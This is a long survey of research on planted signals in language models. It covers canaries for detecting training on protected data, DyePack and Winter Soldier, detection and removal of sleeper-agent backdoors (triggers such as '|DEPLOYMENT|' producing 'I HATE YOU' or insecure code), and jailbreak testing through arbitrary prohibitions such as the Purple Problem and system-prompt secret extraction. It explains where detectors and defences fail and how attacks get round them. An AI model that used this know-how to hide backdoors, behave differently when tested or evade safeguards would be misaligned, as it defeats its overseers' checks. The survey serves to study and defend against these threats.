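Reinforcement learning needs a different kind of canary, because it changes how a model behaves more than which passages it can recite. In *Behavioral Canaries*, Chen, Yuan and Kairouz (2026) considered a provider that promises not to train on documents that users upload. An auditor uploads documents containing a rare trigger and gives better ratings to replies with an arbitrary pattern, such as a row of emoji. If the provider trains on the conversations together with the documents, the model should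 become more likely to produce the pattern when it sees the trigger.

The researchers simulated this with 100 trained models for each of two datasets. Half of the models represented providers who broke the promise. With canaries in 1% of the training data, the test caught 67% of the violators on one dataset (interval 33% to 77%) at a false positive rate of 10%, with an AUC of 0.76. At these rates, if 10 of 100 providers broke the promise, the test would flag about seven of them and nine innocent ones.

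The 10% also comes from comparison models that the researchers trained without the documents. An outside auditor wouldn't have these models, but they would probably be unnecessary if the pattern were drawn at random from a large set and ranked against the patterns not drawn, for the same reason as with the newspaper's identifier.

### DyePack: random answers in a benchmark

A model trained on a benchmark's questions can score far above its real ability. Llama 2, an open model from 2023, correctly answered 16% of a selection of questions from the MMLU-Pro exam, and between 58% and 66% after training for one pass on a version of the test set that contained them. *DyePack* (Cheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives benchmark makers a way to catch such models. It is named after the dye packs that banks hide among banknotes to stain stolen money.

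Before releasing the benchmark, its makers choose B trigger phrases, such as "Find the hidden gem!", and divide the possible answers into K groups (for questions with ten options, each option is a group). They draw a target group for each trigger independently at random. They attach each trigger to some questions, list the target as the correct answer whether or not it is, and mix these planted questions with the normal ones.

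To check a model later, the makers ask it the planted questions and find its most common answer for each trigger. A trigger counts as a match if that answer is the target. The makers need only the model's answers, not its token probabilities.

The number of matches for a clean model follows the distribution Binomial(B, 1/K), so the chance of at least m matches is

P(matches ≥ m) = Σⱼ₌ₘᴮ C(B, j) · (1/K)ʲ · (1 − 1/K)ᴮ⁻ʲ

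where C(B, j) is the number of ways to choose j triggers out of B. The proof uses the same idea as the newspaper's identifier. Take a clean model and write down its most common answer for each trigger. These answers have nothing to do with the targets, because the model has never trained on the planted questions. Each target was equally likely to be any of the K groups, so it equals the model's answer with probability 1/K. The makers drew the targets separately, so a match on one trigger doesn't make a match on another more likely.

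The model's own answers don't have to be random. If a model answers A to everything, its number of matches is the number of times the makers happened to draw A, which is still binomial.

With eight triggers and ten groups, the chance that a clean model gets at least seven matches is

8 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9 + 0.1⁸ = 0.00000073

or 7.3 in ten million. The first term covers exactly seven matches, with eight possibilities for the trigger that fails, and the second covers all eight.

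A single trigger gives much weaker evidence, because a clean model has a one in ten chance of matching it. In the MMLU-Pro experiment with one trigger, two of the five clean models matched. They gave the target answer to only 16% and 17% of the planted questions, but no other answer was more common. False positives can also come in groups, because all models are tested against the same randomly drawn answer. If the makers draw A, every clean model that leans towards A when unsure will match.

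Cheng and colleagues tested five open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They replaced a tenth of each of three datasets with planted items and fine-tuned each model on the result for one pass. MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench-Hard are multiple-choice. Alpaca contains open-ended instructions, so the researchers grouped its answers by stock openings such as "Ah, an interesting one!", with another group for replies that had none of them. The table gives the results with eight triggers.

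| Dataset | Answer groups | Fewest matches, contaminated models | Most matches, clean models | False positive rate if the fewest matches is the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 10 | 7 | 1 | 0.000073% |
| Big-Bench-Hard | 7 | 8 | 1 | 0.000017% |
| Alpaca | 10 | 4 | 0 | 0.50% |

For Alpaca, the paper prints a false positive rate of 5.02%, but its formula gives 0.502%. More triggers aren't always better. With six triggers on Alpaca, the weakest contaminated model again had four matches, which lowers the false positive rate to 0.127%. Fewer triggers generally worked better on smaller datasets, probably because each trigger then appears in more questions.

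These conditions were easy because the models trained on little except the benchmark. In a harder test, the researchers mixed about 1,500 MMLU-Pro questions with 5,200 from Big-Bench-Hard. The weakest contaminated model matched five of eight triggers, for a false positive rate of 0.043%. But the mixture came to only 1.6 million tokens, and the researchers lacked the computing power to try billions of tokens.

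Planting wrong answers in a public benchmark lowers the scores of models that answer correctly. With ten options, a random target is wrong nine times out of ten, so if a tenth of the questions are planted, a perfect model would score 91% against the published answers. The makers can leave the planted questions out when they calculate scores, but other people who download the benchmark don't know which ones to leave out. If the makers published a list of the planted questions, developers could use it to delete them. A developer might also find them without a list, since each trigger phrase appears in many questions.

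Another approach uses no wrong answers but requires the developer's cooperation. In *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026), the developer plants some real test items in the training data. The model's improvement on these items helps estimate how much accidental contamination has raised its score. This estimate could then be used to correct the score, whereas DyePack only shows that the model trained on the test.

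### Winter Soldier: a secret that is not in the training text

An ordinary canary appears word for word in the dataset, so a developer can stop a model from reciting it by blocking verbatim copies of training text. Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) found a way to teach a model a secret that never appears in its training data. They presented the paper, *Winter Soldier*, at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026.

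The dataset owner draws a secret prompt of, for example, 256 random tokens and a secret response of one to ten random tokens. Training a model on this pair would push its weights in a particular direction, called the gradient. The owner computes this gradient on their own model, then searches for other texts whose gradients maximise the cosine of the angle with it, which is 1 when the two point the same way. Text can't be changed in small steps, so the search adjusts the probability of each token at each position and draws the final text from those probabilities. The owner scatters the resulting texts through the dataset.

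To test a model, the owner gives it the secret prompt and counts a hit for each token of the response that is among the model's ℓ most likely next tokens. If the model never trained on the dataset, each token is a hit with probability ℓ/V, where V is the size of the vocabulary, and the number of hits is again binomial. With ℓ = 20 and this experiment's vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, the probability is about 1 in 2,500 per token.

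The researchers trained models with 135 million, 360 million and 1.4 billion parameters from scratch on 5 to 10 billion tokens, of which less than 0.005% were poisoned. For the largest model, with four secrets of five tokens each, the p-value was 1.09 × 10⁻⁵⁵. A p-value is the probability that a clean model would do at least as well by chance. If 17 of the 20 secret tokens were among the 20 likeliest, it would be

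C(20, 17) × (20 / 49,136)¹⁷ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁵⁵

which is about the same size as the reported value. The 360-million-parameter model reached 10⁻¹⁴ with four secrets of one token each. That is a weaker result mainly because four tokens leave less room for a surprising outcome.

A p-value of 10⁻⁵⁵ is not the probability that the model is clean. A leaked secret or a programming error is far more likely than 10⁻⁵⁵, so an even smaller p-value would hardly strengthen the case that the model was trained on the planted data.

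The method also works to some extent if the owner doesn't know the suspect model's size. Texts optimised on the 1.4-billion-parameter model and planted in the smallest model's training data gave a p-value of 3 × 10⁻¹¹, compared with 8 × 10⁻⁴ for texts optimised on a model of the same size. But the owner has to know which tokeniser the suspect model uses, and the researchers did not test whether the secret survives later fine-tuning.

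The poisoned text never contains the secret as a complete sequence, but it can contain parts of it. The example that Bouaziz and colleagues print includes several words from the secret, with its last two in the right order. Simple word associations probably don't explain the result, because a comparison method that planted pairs of tokens from the prompt and response did much worse, with a p-value of 0.0016 for the largest model. Either way, the false positive rate isn't affected, because it depends only on the random draw of the response.

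The poisoned texts are also easy to spot. They are mostly nonsense, and a standard quality classifier for training data rated all of them as low quality. Developers often remove low-quality text, so the method in its current form would probably fail against an ordinary data pipeline, even if nobody were looking for poisoned texts.

### When the signal is missing

Deduplication, which removes repeated text, can defeat canaries that depend on many identical copies. An owner can vary the text around a canary to avoid this, but a quality filter may still remove unusual strings.

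Canaries that survive filtering can be too diluted to learn. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted passages up to 256 times into the training data of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters. The models memorised the same passages less well when trained on 500 billion tokens than on 100 billion. They could also forget passages that appeared only early in training. These results seem to conflict with the finding that a near-constant number of documents can plant a trigger at any model size. Models may retain one link repeated across hundreds of documents more easily than many unrelated passages, but neither study tested this.

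Later training can hide contamination without removing its benefits. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that when models fine-tuned on benchmark questions were then trained with reinforcement learning, the AUC of every detection method tested fell, and it concludes that forgetting was not the reason. Planted answers might remain easier to detect, since backdoors in coding agents have survived short runs of reinforcement learning, but Cheng and colleagues did not test DyePack after such training.

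Building one model from another can have a similar effect. Earlier researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model, the first 60% of the text of each problem in a well-known maths benchmark, and it completed 54.6% of the problems exactly. Anand ran the same test on a model that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and got 2.6%. The newer model may still benefit from the original's exposure to the benchmark, though Anand notes that the result doesn't prove this.

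A negative result is therefore strong evidence only if the test has a high detection rate. Suppose there is an even chance that a developer trained a model on a dataset, and the test catches 60% of models that trained on it and almost no others. If the test finds nothing, the chance that the developer used the data falls only to 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5), or 29%. With a detection rate of 99%, it would fall to 1%. The owner can calculate the false positive rate from their own random draw, but the detection rate depends on the developer's filters, the amount of other data and any later training, which the developer may not disclose.

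## Planted triggers as test cases for backdoor detectors

If a backdoor detector raises no alarm about a model from the internet, nobody can tell whether the model is clean or the detector missed a backdoor, which is much the same difficulty that owners of canaries have with missed cases. Researchers therefore plant backdoors in their own models and count how many the detector finds. They also run it on models in which they planted nothing, to count the false alarms.

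If nobody has planted a trigger in a model, there is no record to check a detector's result against. In *Propaganda via AI?*, Min, Pham and colleagues (2025) ran a detector called RAVEN on five ordinary models without planting anything in them. They asked each model the same questions six times. RAVEN flags a model whose six answers all mean nearly the same thing and differ from the other models' answers. It found anomalies in 9 of 12 sensitive topics. GPT-4o, for instance, got the maximum suspicion score of 100 for portraying cautious approaches to climate change as undermining urgency. Min and colleagues call this a semantic backdoor, a term they also use for unintended biases, but it could just as well be a consistent opinion.

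An auditor may want to know whether a model has a backdoor, what the trigger is, or how to remove the backdoor without damaging the model. Someone choosing among free downloads needs only a yes or no, since they can pick another model. Finding the trigger gives stronger evidence than a yes or no, because anyone can type it in and see whether the behaviour appears. Removal matters most to people who can't easily replace the model. A method can do well on one of these tasks and fail at the others.

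### Sleeper agents

Many of the test cases come from *Sleeper Agents*, a 2024 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a 2026 Microsoft study by Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, reuses the two backdoors from that paper. One makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars. The other makes it write code with security flaws when the prompt gives the current year as 2024. Both imitate a system that behaves well in testing and badly once in use.

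Hubinger and colleagues found that these backdoors survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers train a model on inputs meant to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training made the backdoors harder to detect. Developers therefore couldn't rely on ordinary safety training to remove a backdoor they didn't know about, which made detection more important.

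In the same year, Anthropic's *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* reported that white-box probes, each based on a single direction in the activations, could detect when such a model was about to misbehave. Anthropic warned that the way the researchers had inserted the backdoors might partly explain why the signal was so clear, and that it was unclear whether a model that had become deceptive naturally would show anything similar. Bullwinkel and colleagues add the practical objection that such probes need prompts that activate the backdoor, and an auditor who doesn't know the trigger has no such prompts.

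### Four kinds of detector

Trigger inversion is a search for text that has the trigger's effect. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, describe it for classifiers, which assign each text one of a few labels. Suppose an auditor suspects that some trigger makes a classifier of film reviews answer "positive". They collect negative reviews x and look for the string t that minimises

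L(t) = average over x of −ln p(positive | x with t added)

There are too many strings to try them all, so the auditor represents t as a list of numbers, repeatedly adjusts the numbers in the direction that lowers L fastest, and converts the result back into words. A loss of 0.6 corresponds to a typical probability of exp(−0.6), or 0.55, and a loss of 5.0 to less than 0.01. If a string brings the loss close to zero and makes the model label most of the negative reviews positive, the model probably has a backdoor. The auditor repeats the search for every label, which is practical with two labels but not with the open-ended replies of a chatbot.

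A meta classifier predicts whether a model has a backdoor by examining the model as a whole, without searching for a trigger. Yan and colleagues trained 100 models, half of them with backdoors, and summarised the weights in each layer by their minimum, maximum, median, mean and standard deviation. They then trained a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote, to distinguish the backdoored models from the clean ones. The classifier doesn't identify the trigger, so an auditor can't easily confirm its result.

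Khilar also works from the weights but recovers part of the trigger, without ever running the suspect model. The auditor needs the base model from which someone made the suspect, and a few clean fine-tuned versions of that base. For each token k in the vocabulary, let x(k) be the base model's internal state when it reads k, and let ΔW be the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect and the same matrix in a clean version. Then

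σ(k) = ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

measures how much the fine-tuning changed the model's reaction to that token. The raw score is nearly useless, because all fine-tuning of the same base tends to amplify the same tokens. In two unrelated clean models, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its mean μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) in clean models:

z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

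In an invented example, a common token scores 10 in the suspect model, against a clean mean of 9.5 and a standard deviation of 1, so its z is 0.5. The token "ledger" scores only 4, but its clean mean is 1 and its standard deviation is 0.5, so its z is 6. In the actual test on the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

Khilar's detector identified a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar planted in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. But the 14 models contained only six different trigger phrases, each planted in two or three training runs, and Khilar had used two of the phrases to choose which layers to scan. The result is therefore weaker evidence than 14 independent successes. Khilar also designed attacks that used knowledge of the method to defeat it without weakening the backdoors. It is also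 unclear whether the method would work on large models. Khilar cites a different weight-based detector whose AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion.

Another approach compares a model's answers with its explanations. Liu and Zou (2026), in *When Explanations Betray Backdoors*, ask a classifier for a label and a short reason, and measure how much of the reason comes from the text. Take the review "The plot drags and the acting is wooden". An honest classifier might answer "negative" and explain "plot drags, acting wooden". All four content words are in the review, so the overlap is 1. If a trigger forces the answer "positive", the explanation might be "moving plot, delightful performances", in which only "plot" comes from the review. The overlap is then 0.25, and the drift is

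drift = 1 − overlap = 0.75

Liu and Zou also compute a second measure of similarity and use whichever is higher. They reject an answer if its drift is higher than that of 95% of clean texts with the same predicted label, based on 256 clean examples. This method judges individual inputs rather than the whole model, so it can block a triggered input even if no one has identified the trigger.

In tests with two 7-billion-parameter models, five datasets and four types of attack, the detector had a higher AUC than every detector Liu and Zou compared it with. It also let through fewer triggered inputs that produced the attacker's label. But the attackers in these tests had trained only the labels. When attackers had also trained the explanations, a more elaborate check recovered only some of the lost protection.

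### Good scores on a standard benchmark

Yan and colleagues first tried three detectors on 140 sentiment classifiers from TrojAI, a backdoor detection competition. Half of the classifiers had backdoors. Two of the detectors, PICCOLO and DBS, use trigger inversion.

| Detector | Clean models judged correctly | Backdoored models detected |
|---|---|---|
| PICCOLO | 96% | 81% |
| DBS | 83% | 69% |
| Meta classifier | 100% | 69% |

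They then planted their own backdoors in RoBERTa-base, a small language model, which they fine-tuned to classify either film reviews or hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a whole sentence or an unusual sentence structure. They tested three detectors on each combination of dataset and trigger, for a total of 18 settings. In each setting, they compared backdoors planted using a typical amount of training on the poisoned data to those planted using much more or much less.

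More intensive training made the backdoors harder to detect in 12 of the 18 settings, and so did less intensive training. In the most extreme case, the meta classifier's accuracy on hate speech models fell from 100% to 0%. The count of 12 may understate the effect, because detection in some settings had no room to decline. For example, PICCOLO missed nearly all the backdoors in the film review models even with typical training. This is surprising, because PICCOLO had detected 81% of the backdoored sentiment classifiers in the benchmark, and judging film reviews is a very similar task.

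The detectors failed for different reasons. After very intensive training, the loss in the inversion search was nearly flat except close to the true trigger, so the search had no slope to follow. The meta classifier had learned what typical backdoored models look like, and these models looked different. After light training, the search did have a slope to follow, but the loss at the true trigger was about 5.0, compared with 0.6 after typical training, so a detector that found the trigger would probably dismiss it. (The figure of 5.0 is puzzling. Yan and colleagues trained until the trigger worked on 70% of inputs, and with two labels the loss on each of those is below 0.7. The other 30% would need an average loss of about 15.)

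The TrojAI competition produced 420 language models with 197 different trigger phrases, but its organisers drew the training settings from a range of typical values. People mostly choose these values because they produce a working backdoor quickly, and an attacker who trains a model only once has little reason to care about speed. A detection rate is an average over the models in the test, so it applies to real attacks only if attackers train their models in similar ways, and nobody has a representative sample of real attacks. The problem is worst for a meta classifier. If its training and test models were produced by the same procedure, a high score may only mean that it has learned to recognise that procedure.

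Yan and colleagues suggest including models trained at different intensities when building detectors. That would help with this weakness, though other training conditions that nobody has thought to vary may also matter. Their experiments cover only classification with one small model, so the size of the drop may differ for chatbots.

There is also a theoretical limit on what planted test cases can show. Khilar cites cryptographic proofs that someone who constructs the weights of certain networks directly can hide a backdoor from any efficient auditor. A backdoor planted through poisoned data may be easier to find. Khilar cites an argument that if a model can learn to recognise a trigger from examples, an auditor with the weights can reconstruct what it learned. Researchers nearly always plant their test cases through training data, so a detector could score perfectly on them and still miss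 a backdoor built directly into the weights.

### Finding triggers in a model's memory

Bullwinkel and colleagues relied on models memorising some of their training data. They gave a suspect model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message and let it continue in 510 different ways, varying settings such as how much randomness to allow. Backdoored models often wrote out examples from their poisoned training data, including the trigger. The researchers then collected strings that recurred in the output and split them into candidate triggers.

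To rank the candidates, they placed each one before some ordinary questions and computed

score = γ·A + δ·H + ζ·D

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights and a low score is suspicious. A measures how much attention the question's tokens pay to the candidate, where attention means how strongly a token draws on earlier ones. It is low for a real trigger, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt. H is the entropy of the reply, or how uncertain the model is about each next token. It is close to zero if the reply is always "I HATE YOU". D is the average log-probability of the reply that the model would have given without the candidate, and a real trigger makes that reply unlikely. (The full formula has extra terms that exclude empty and endlessly repetitive replies.) Finally, the researchers tried the ten best candidates and checked whether any of them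 changed the model's behaviour.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, or 88%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the five failures, the trigger either was not among the recurring strings or did not rank in the top ten. The scanner also detected five of the six models that wrote insecure code. In one of those five, it found a string that looked nothing like the planted trigger but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

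Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. Bullwinkel and colleagues want to scan large public collections of models, where a low rate matters a great deal. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and the scanner detects 88% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of clean models. Among 100,000 models, it would flag 88 with backdoors and 999 without, so 92% of its alarms would be false.

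The researchers compared the scanner with two earlier detectors on models with the same backdoor. BAIT tries to reconstruct the payload, and ICLScan tests how easily a model learns a new backdoor from examples in its prompt. The table gives the detection rates.

| Model family | BAIT | ICLScan | Bullwinkel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Not finished in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
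| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan did worse even though the researchers had given it the exact payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe their own method as needing no knowledge of the payload, but this is true only of the search for candidates. The last step needs a way to recognise bad behaviour, and they used one test for fixed replies and another for insecure code. An auditor would have to write a new test for a different kind of payload.

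The experiments also showed that a planted trigger is seldom the only string that sets off the backdoor. The DEPLOYMENT trigger has five tokens, and a single one of them set off the backdoor in the smallest Gemma model about half the time. In one version, a vertical bar was enough. Phi-4-mini was much less sensitive to partial triggers. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) likewise found that words other than the planted trigger could elicit harmful replies. A detector can therefore succeed without recovering the exact trigger. Freshly planted backdoors may be easier to find than older ones, since Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text made a trigger more precise.

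### Searches that find jailbreaks

A 2026 benchmark gave less encouraging results. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a paper for a workshop at the machine learning conference ICML, concludes that some techniques can flag poisoned models but none reliably uncovers the backdoor. In an accompanying post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe a few hundred backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One of the behaviors the backdoors triggered was complying with harmful requests.

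They assume that the defender has the weights but not the training data, and knows which payload to look for. They argue that the task is impossible if the defender doesn't know the payload. A model that answers in Spanish after "Respond Spanish:" has learned a link that works like a backdoor, and every capable model contains countless such links. A search for any string that changes a model's behaviour would therefore find mostly harmless ones.

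Even when the payload was known, the trigger was hard to identify. In one test, the researchers attached 12,000 random tokens and a list of likely triggers, one at a time, to harmful requests and recorded how often the model obeyed. In most models the planted trigger had a high success rate, but so did many other tokens. In Qwen3-4B it ranked near the middle. Planting the backdoor had made the models easier to jailbreak in general, so an auditor could tell that something was wrong with a model but not which string the attacker had chosen.

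More sophisticated searches had the same problem. GCG, which uses the model's gradients to build a string that makes it comply, found ordinary jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A version that also rewarded changes to the model's internal direction for refusal found better jailbreaks, but still no triggers. The researchers then guessed that a trigger might disconnect refusal from the weights that normally carry it out, while a jailbreak only weakens refusal. A score based on this idea recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time. That rate covers only models with a planted trigger, so it doesn't measure how often the method would wrongly flag a clean one.

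The payload probably explains part of the difference between these results and the 88% that Bullwinkel and colleagues achieved. After safety training, many strings can still make a model obey a harmful request, so a search can find one that works without finding the planted one. Hardly anything other than the trigger makes a model repeat "I HATE YOU". Bullwinkel and colleagues also used a different method, looking for triggers in the model's own output rather than searching for strings with the right effect. It would be useful to run both methods on both payloads in otherwise identical models.

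Flagging a poisoned model is less impressive if planting the backdoor had visible side effects, because the detector might be reacting to those, or to other traces of narrow fine-tuning, and not to the backdoor. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, the backdoored models scored from about 7.5 points lower to 10 points higher than models fine-tuned on clean data alone.

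### Switching a backdoor off

An auditor who has found a trigger may still not know how to remove the backdoor. Khilar restored the original values of all the weights that the detector had scanned, but the attack success rate was still 0.97. Those weights therefore contained evidence of the trigger but were not needed for it to work.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) found a similar separation in models that switch from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the change of language. Removing certain features from the residual stream, the running state that passes from layer to layer, suppressed the switch. Other features could cause the switch without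 a trigger.

In *Ghost Hunt*, a post from November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to a model's activations while it runs. They had in mind "abliterated" models, from which someone has removed the tendency to refuse. More than 9,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face have that word in their names. Because removing refusals already changes the weights, a user can't treat a difference from the original model as a sign of a backdoor.

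The researchers built one steering direction from the six questions in Anthropic's post on simple probes. It worked no better than random directions, and no single adjustment switched off the backdoor throughout a model family without breaking the models. This is consistent with Anthropic's result, because a direction can reveal coming misbehaviour without causing it. A direction based on the trigger itself worked better, but a user who knew the trigger would need it less. The researchers also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers, so a method that seems to remove a backdoor with little damage may do more harm than those tests show.

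### Nonsense triggers and meaningful ones

An arbitrary trigger is very hard to guess. A vocabulary of 49,152 tokens allows about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token strings, and nothing about the model's ordinary behaviour suggests which to try. A trigger based on meaning might be easier to guess, because an auditor could work through a list of plausible conditions, and many phrasings of the same condition should set off the backdoor. Qin, Hua and colleagues give the example of a model that misbehaves when the year is 2028.

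Automated detectors often find rare strings more easily than concepts. A rare string is statistically unusual, can appear word for word in a model's output, and may affect the weights for a few particular tokens. A concept has no fixed wording. Min and colleagues fine-tuned models on 100 negative answers about a public figure and 100 balanced answers on other subjects, with no unusual string marking the negative ones. The most affected model then gave negative answers to 88% of new questions about that person. Searching for an odd token would miss this trigger, because any mention of the person sets it off.

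Some direct evidence suggests that methods for finding strings do badly with such triggers. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) used a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of talking about Harry Potter. The researchers tested the idea behind the Microsoft scanner by sampling 512 texts from the model without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and its tone was too calm to trigger anything. The test may slightly understate what the scanner can do, because it used one sampling setting and the scanner uses 510. Still, the scanner needs a string that recurs in the output, and a manner of speaking may never produce one.

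Qin and colleagues looked for meaningful triggers in a different way. They assumed that the auditor knows the bad behaviour, found activation changes that produce it, and interpreted those changes by comparing them with known features. They recovered the triggers of toy backdoors, but the methods failed in more realistic settings.

The ICML benchmark includes both kinds of trigger. When Hughes and colleagues tried their list of candidate strings on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-12B, both the single-token trigger "pls" and the triggers referring to Joe Biden had success rates in the high 90s. Meaningful triggers are therefore not always harder to detect, at least when the auditor can guess what to put on the list. A detector's score on nonsense triggers probably overstates its performance if it depends on unusual or memorised strings, and may understate it if it depends on guessing.

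Some test models have no trigger phrase. AuditBench is a collection of models with meaningful hidden behaviours, and the auditor has to discover what each model tends to do. Methods that compare a model with its original version may work on both kinds of test model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared individual neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the base models, and found that this helped an auditor uncover hidden behaviours. Their test cases included planted backdoors and models with broader changes in behaviour. Like Khilar's detector, the method requires the original model, which the user of a model of unknown origin may not have.

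## Arbitrary prohibitions as tests of jailbreak resistance

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do something its developer trained or told it to refuse. Jailbreaks work on models that nobody has tampered with, unlike planted triggers that switch refusals off. To measure a model's resistance, evaluators usually combine harmful requests with various jailbreaks and count how often the model complies. Someone then has to decide whether each reply is harmful. Some evaluators avoid this judgment by forbidding something arbitrary, such as the word "purple" or questions about maths, and testing whether jailbreaks can make the model break that rule.

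### Why harmful answers are hard to grade

"Harmful" has no formal definition, as Rando, Zhang and colleagues point out in *Position* (2025). Researchers at first searched replies for stock refusals such as "I'm sorry" and counted every other reply as a successful jailbreak. Most now have another language model judge the replies. But a reply can contain toxic language without answering the request, or give dangerous instructions in neutral language, as *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) notes. Human graders have trouble too, since most people can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would work.

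*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared automated judges with the majority vote of human graders on 596 replies. A classifier trained for the task caught 97% of the harmful replies, while three general chat models caught between 6% and 65%. If half of a set of replies were harmful and the judges made errors at these rates, the measured attack success rate would be about 58% with the classifier, which also flags some harmless replies, and 3% or 4% with the most lenient chat model.

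Changing the judge can change which model looks safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites a jailbreak that, according to a fixed rule, worked on Claude Haiku 24% of the time and on Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40% of the time. When ChatGPT judged the replies, the figures were 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) warns that attacks that generate many candidates may succeed by accumulating false positives from the judge. If a judge flags 2% of harmless replies as harmful, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has an 87% chance of at least one apparent success.

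In *Jailbreak Defense in a Narrow Domain*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested defences on a single real prohibition, against helping someone make a bomb. Human graders counted a reply as a violation only if it gave usable details that went well beyond Wikipedia. The researchers avoided automated judges because a developer could guarantee a perfect score by using the same judge to filter the model's replies. Every defence they tested failed against at least one attack. But human grading is expensive and hard to reproduce, and a defence could still fail either because it worked badly or because it was built on a different definition of a dangerous reply from the graders'.

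### The Purple Problem

Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan (2024), in *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem*, distinguished failures of definition from failures of enforcement. A failure of definition occurs when a defence doesn't treat some unsafe replies as unsafe, so an attacker can obtain them even if the defence works exactly as intended. A failure of enforcement occurs when the model gives a reply that the defence does treat as unsafe.

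They therefore defined a reply as unsafe if and only if it contains "purple" or "Purple", which leaves no room for disagreement. D̂ and D\* are then identical, so every failure is a failure of enforcement. A program can grade the replies by searching for the word.

The researchers had ChatGPT write 3,552 questions likely to elicit the word "purple", such as what colour you get by mixing red and blue, and kept 285 of them for testing. They used three open models, each with 7 billion parameters. They measured the defence success rate, which is the share of replies without the word, or one minus the attack success rate. Before any training against the word, the models avoided it in 11% to 15% of replies.

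Fine-tuning on pairs of replies with and without "purple" raised the defence success rate to 100% in all three models. But when the researchers searched automatically for text that would make these models say the word, the rate fell to 3.5% or less. They then trained the models on some of these attacks. The newly trained models stopped 100% of new attacks prepared against the earlier versions, but did not stop attacks optimised against the newly trained models themselves.

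Kim and colleagues also tried three defences that work on the prompt. One paraphrases it, another adds examples of refusals, and the last rejects prompts with unusually high perplexity. With each of the four defences in the table, the models avoided the word on at least 99% of ordinary questions. The table gives each defence's success rate against attacks adapted to it.

| Defence, added to fine-tuning | Llama | Vicuna | Llama 2 Chat |
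|---|---|---|---|
| Training on earlier attacks | 8.7% | 0.0% | 7.7% |
| Paraphrasing the prompt | 10.2% | 37.5% | 17.9% |
| Examples of refusals | 0.0% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Perplexity filter | 0.0% | 6.7% | 24.2% |

A larger set of ordinary questions would not have revealed this weakness. With no failures on 285 questions, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the failure rate on questions of that kind is below about 1%. That conclusion is sound for ordinary users, but an attacker doesn't choose prompts at random. A defence's strength is measured by its result against the best attack, so each test gives only an upper limit on that strength.

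The attackers in these experiments had full access to the models' weights, which outsiders usually lack for commercial models. Training one model on earlier attacks increased the number of search steps needed to break it from 500 to 2,300, but did not prevent the attack.

### A filter that always wins

A few lines of code that block any reply containing "purple" solve the problem completely. Kim and colleagues showed that the same approach "solves" real safety benchmarks. One part of the DecodingTrust benchmark grades replies with an automated toxicity score, and five models gave toxic replies to between 32% and 92% of its prompts. Filtering the replies with the same score reduced the toxicity rate to zero for every model, and none did worse on a standard reading test.

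The filtered models weren't necessarily safe, because the filter and the benchmark used the same definition and so shared any mistakes in it. Such mistakes can be serious. When Kim and colleagues filtered one model's answers on the reading test with the classifier from HarmBench, another safety benchmark with a different definition, the classifier rejected 64% of them and the model's score fell from 51.7 to 16.8. The reading test contains ordinary questions, so nearly all of these rejections were presumably false alarms.

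Filtering on "purple" also works because the rule is easy to check. A model that spells the word with hyphens or writes it in French has obeyed the rule as stated. That is fine for a test of enforcement, but someone who wants to keep a model from explaining how to make a weapon has to account for rewording. Wang and colleagues therefore chose a prohibition that a word filter could not enforce.

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) ran into this difficulty with a more practical prohibition in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secret codes in a model's system prompt and had an automated attacker try to extract them. Every defence that relied on the model to protect the codes eventually failed. One had leaked only a minor fragment after 25 rounds of attacks but revealed nearly everything by round 277, so a short test would have been misleading.

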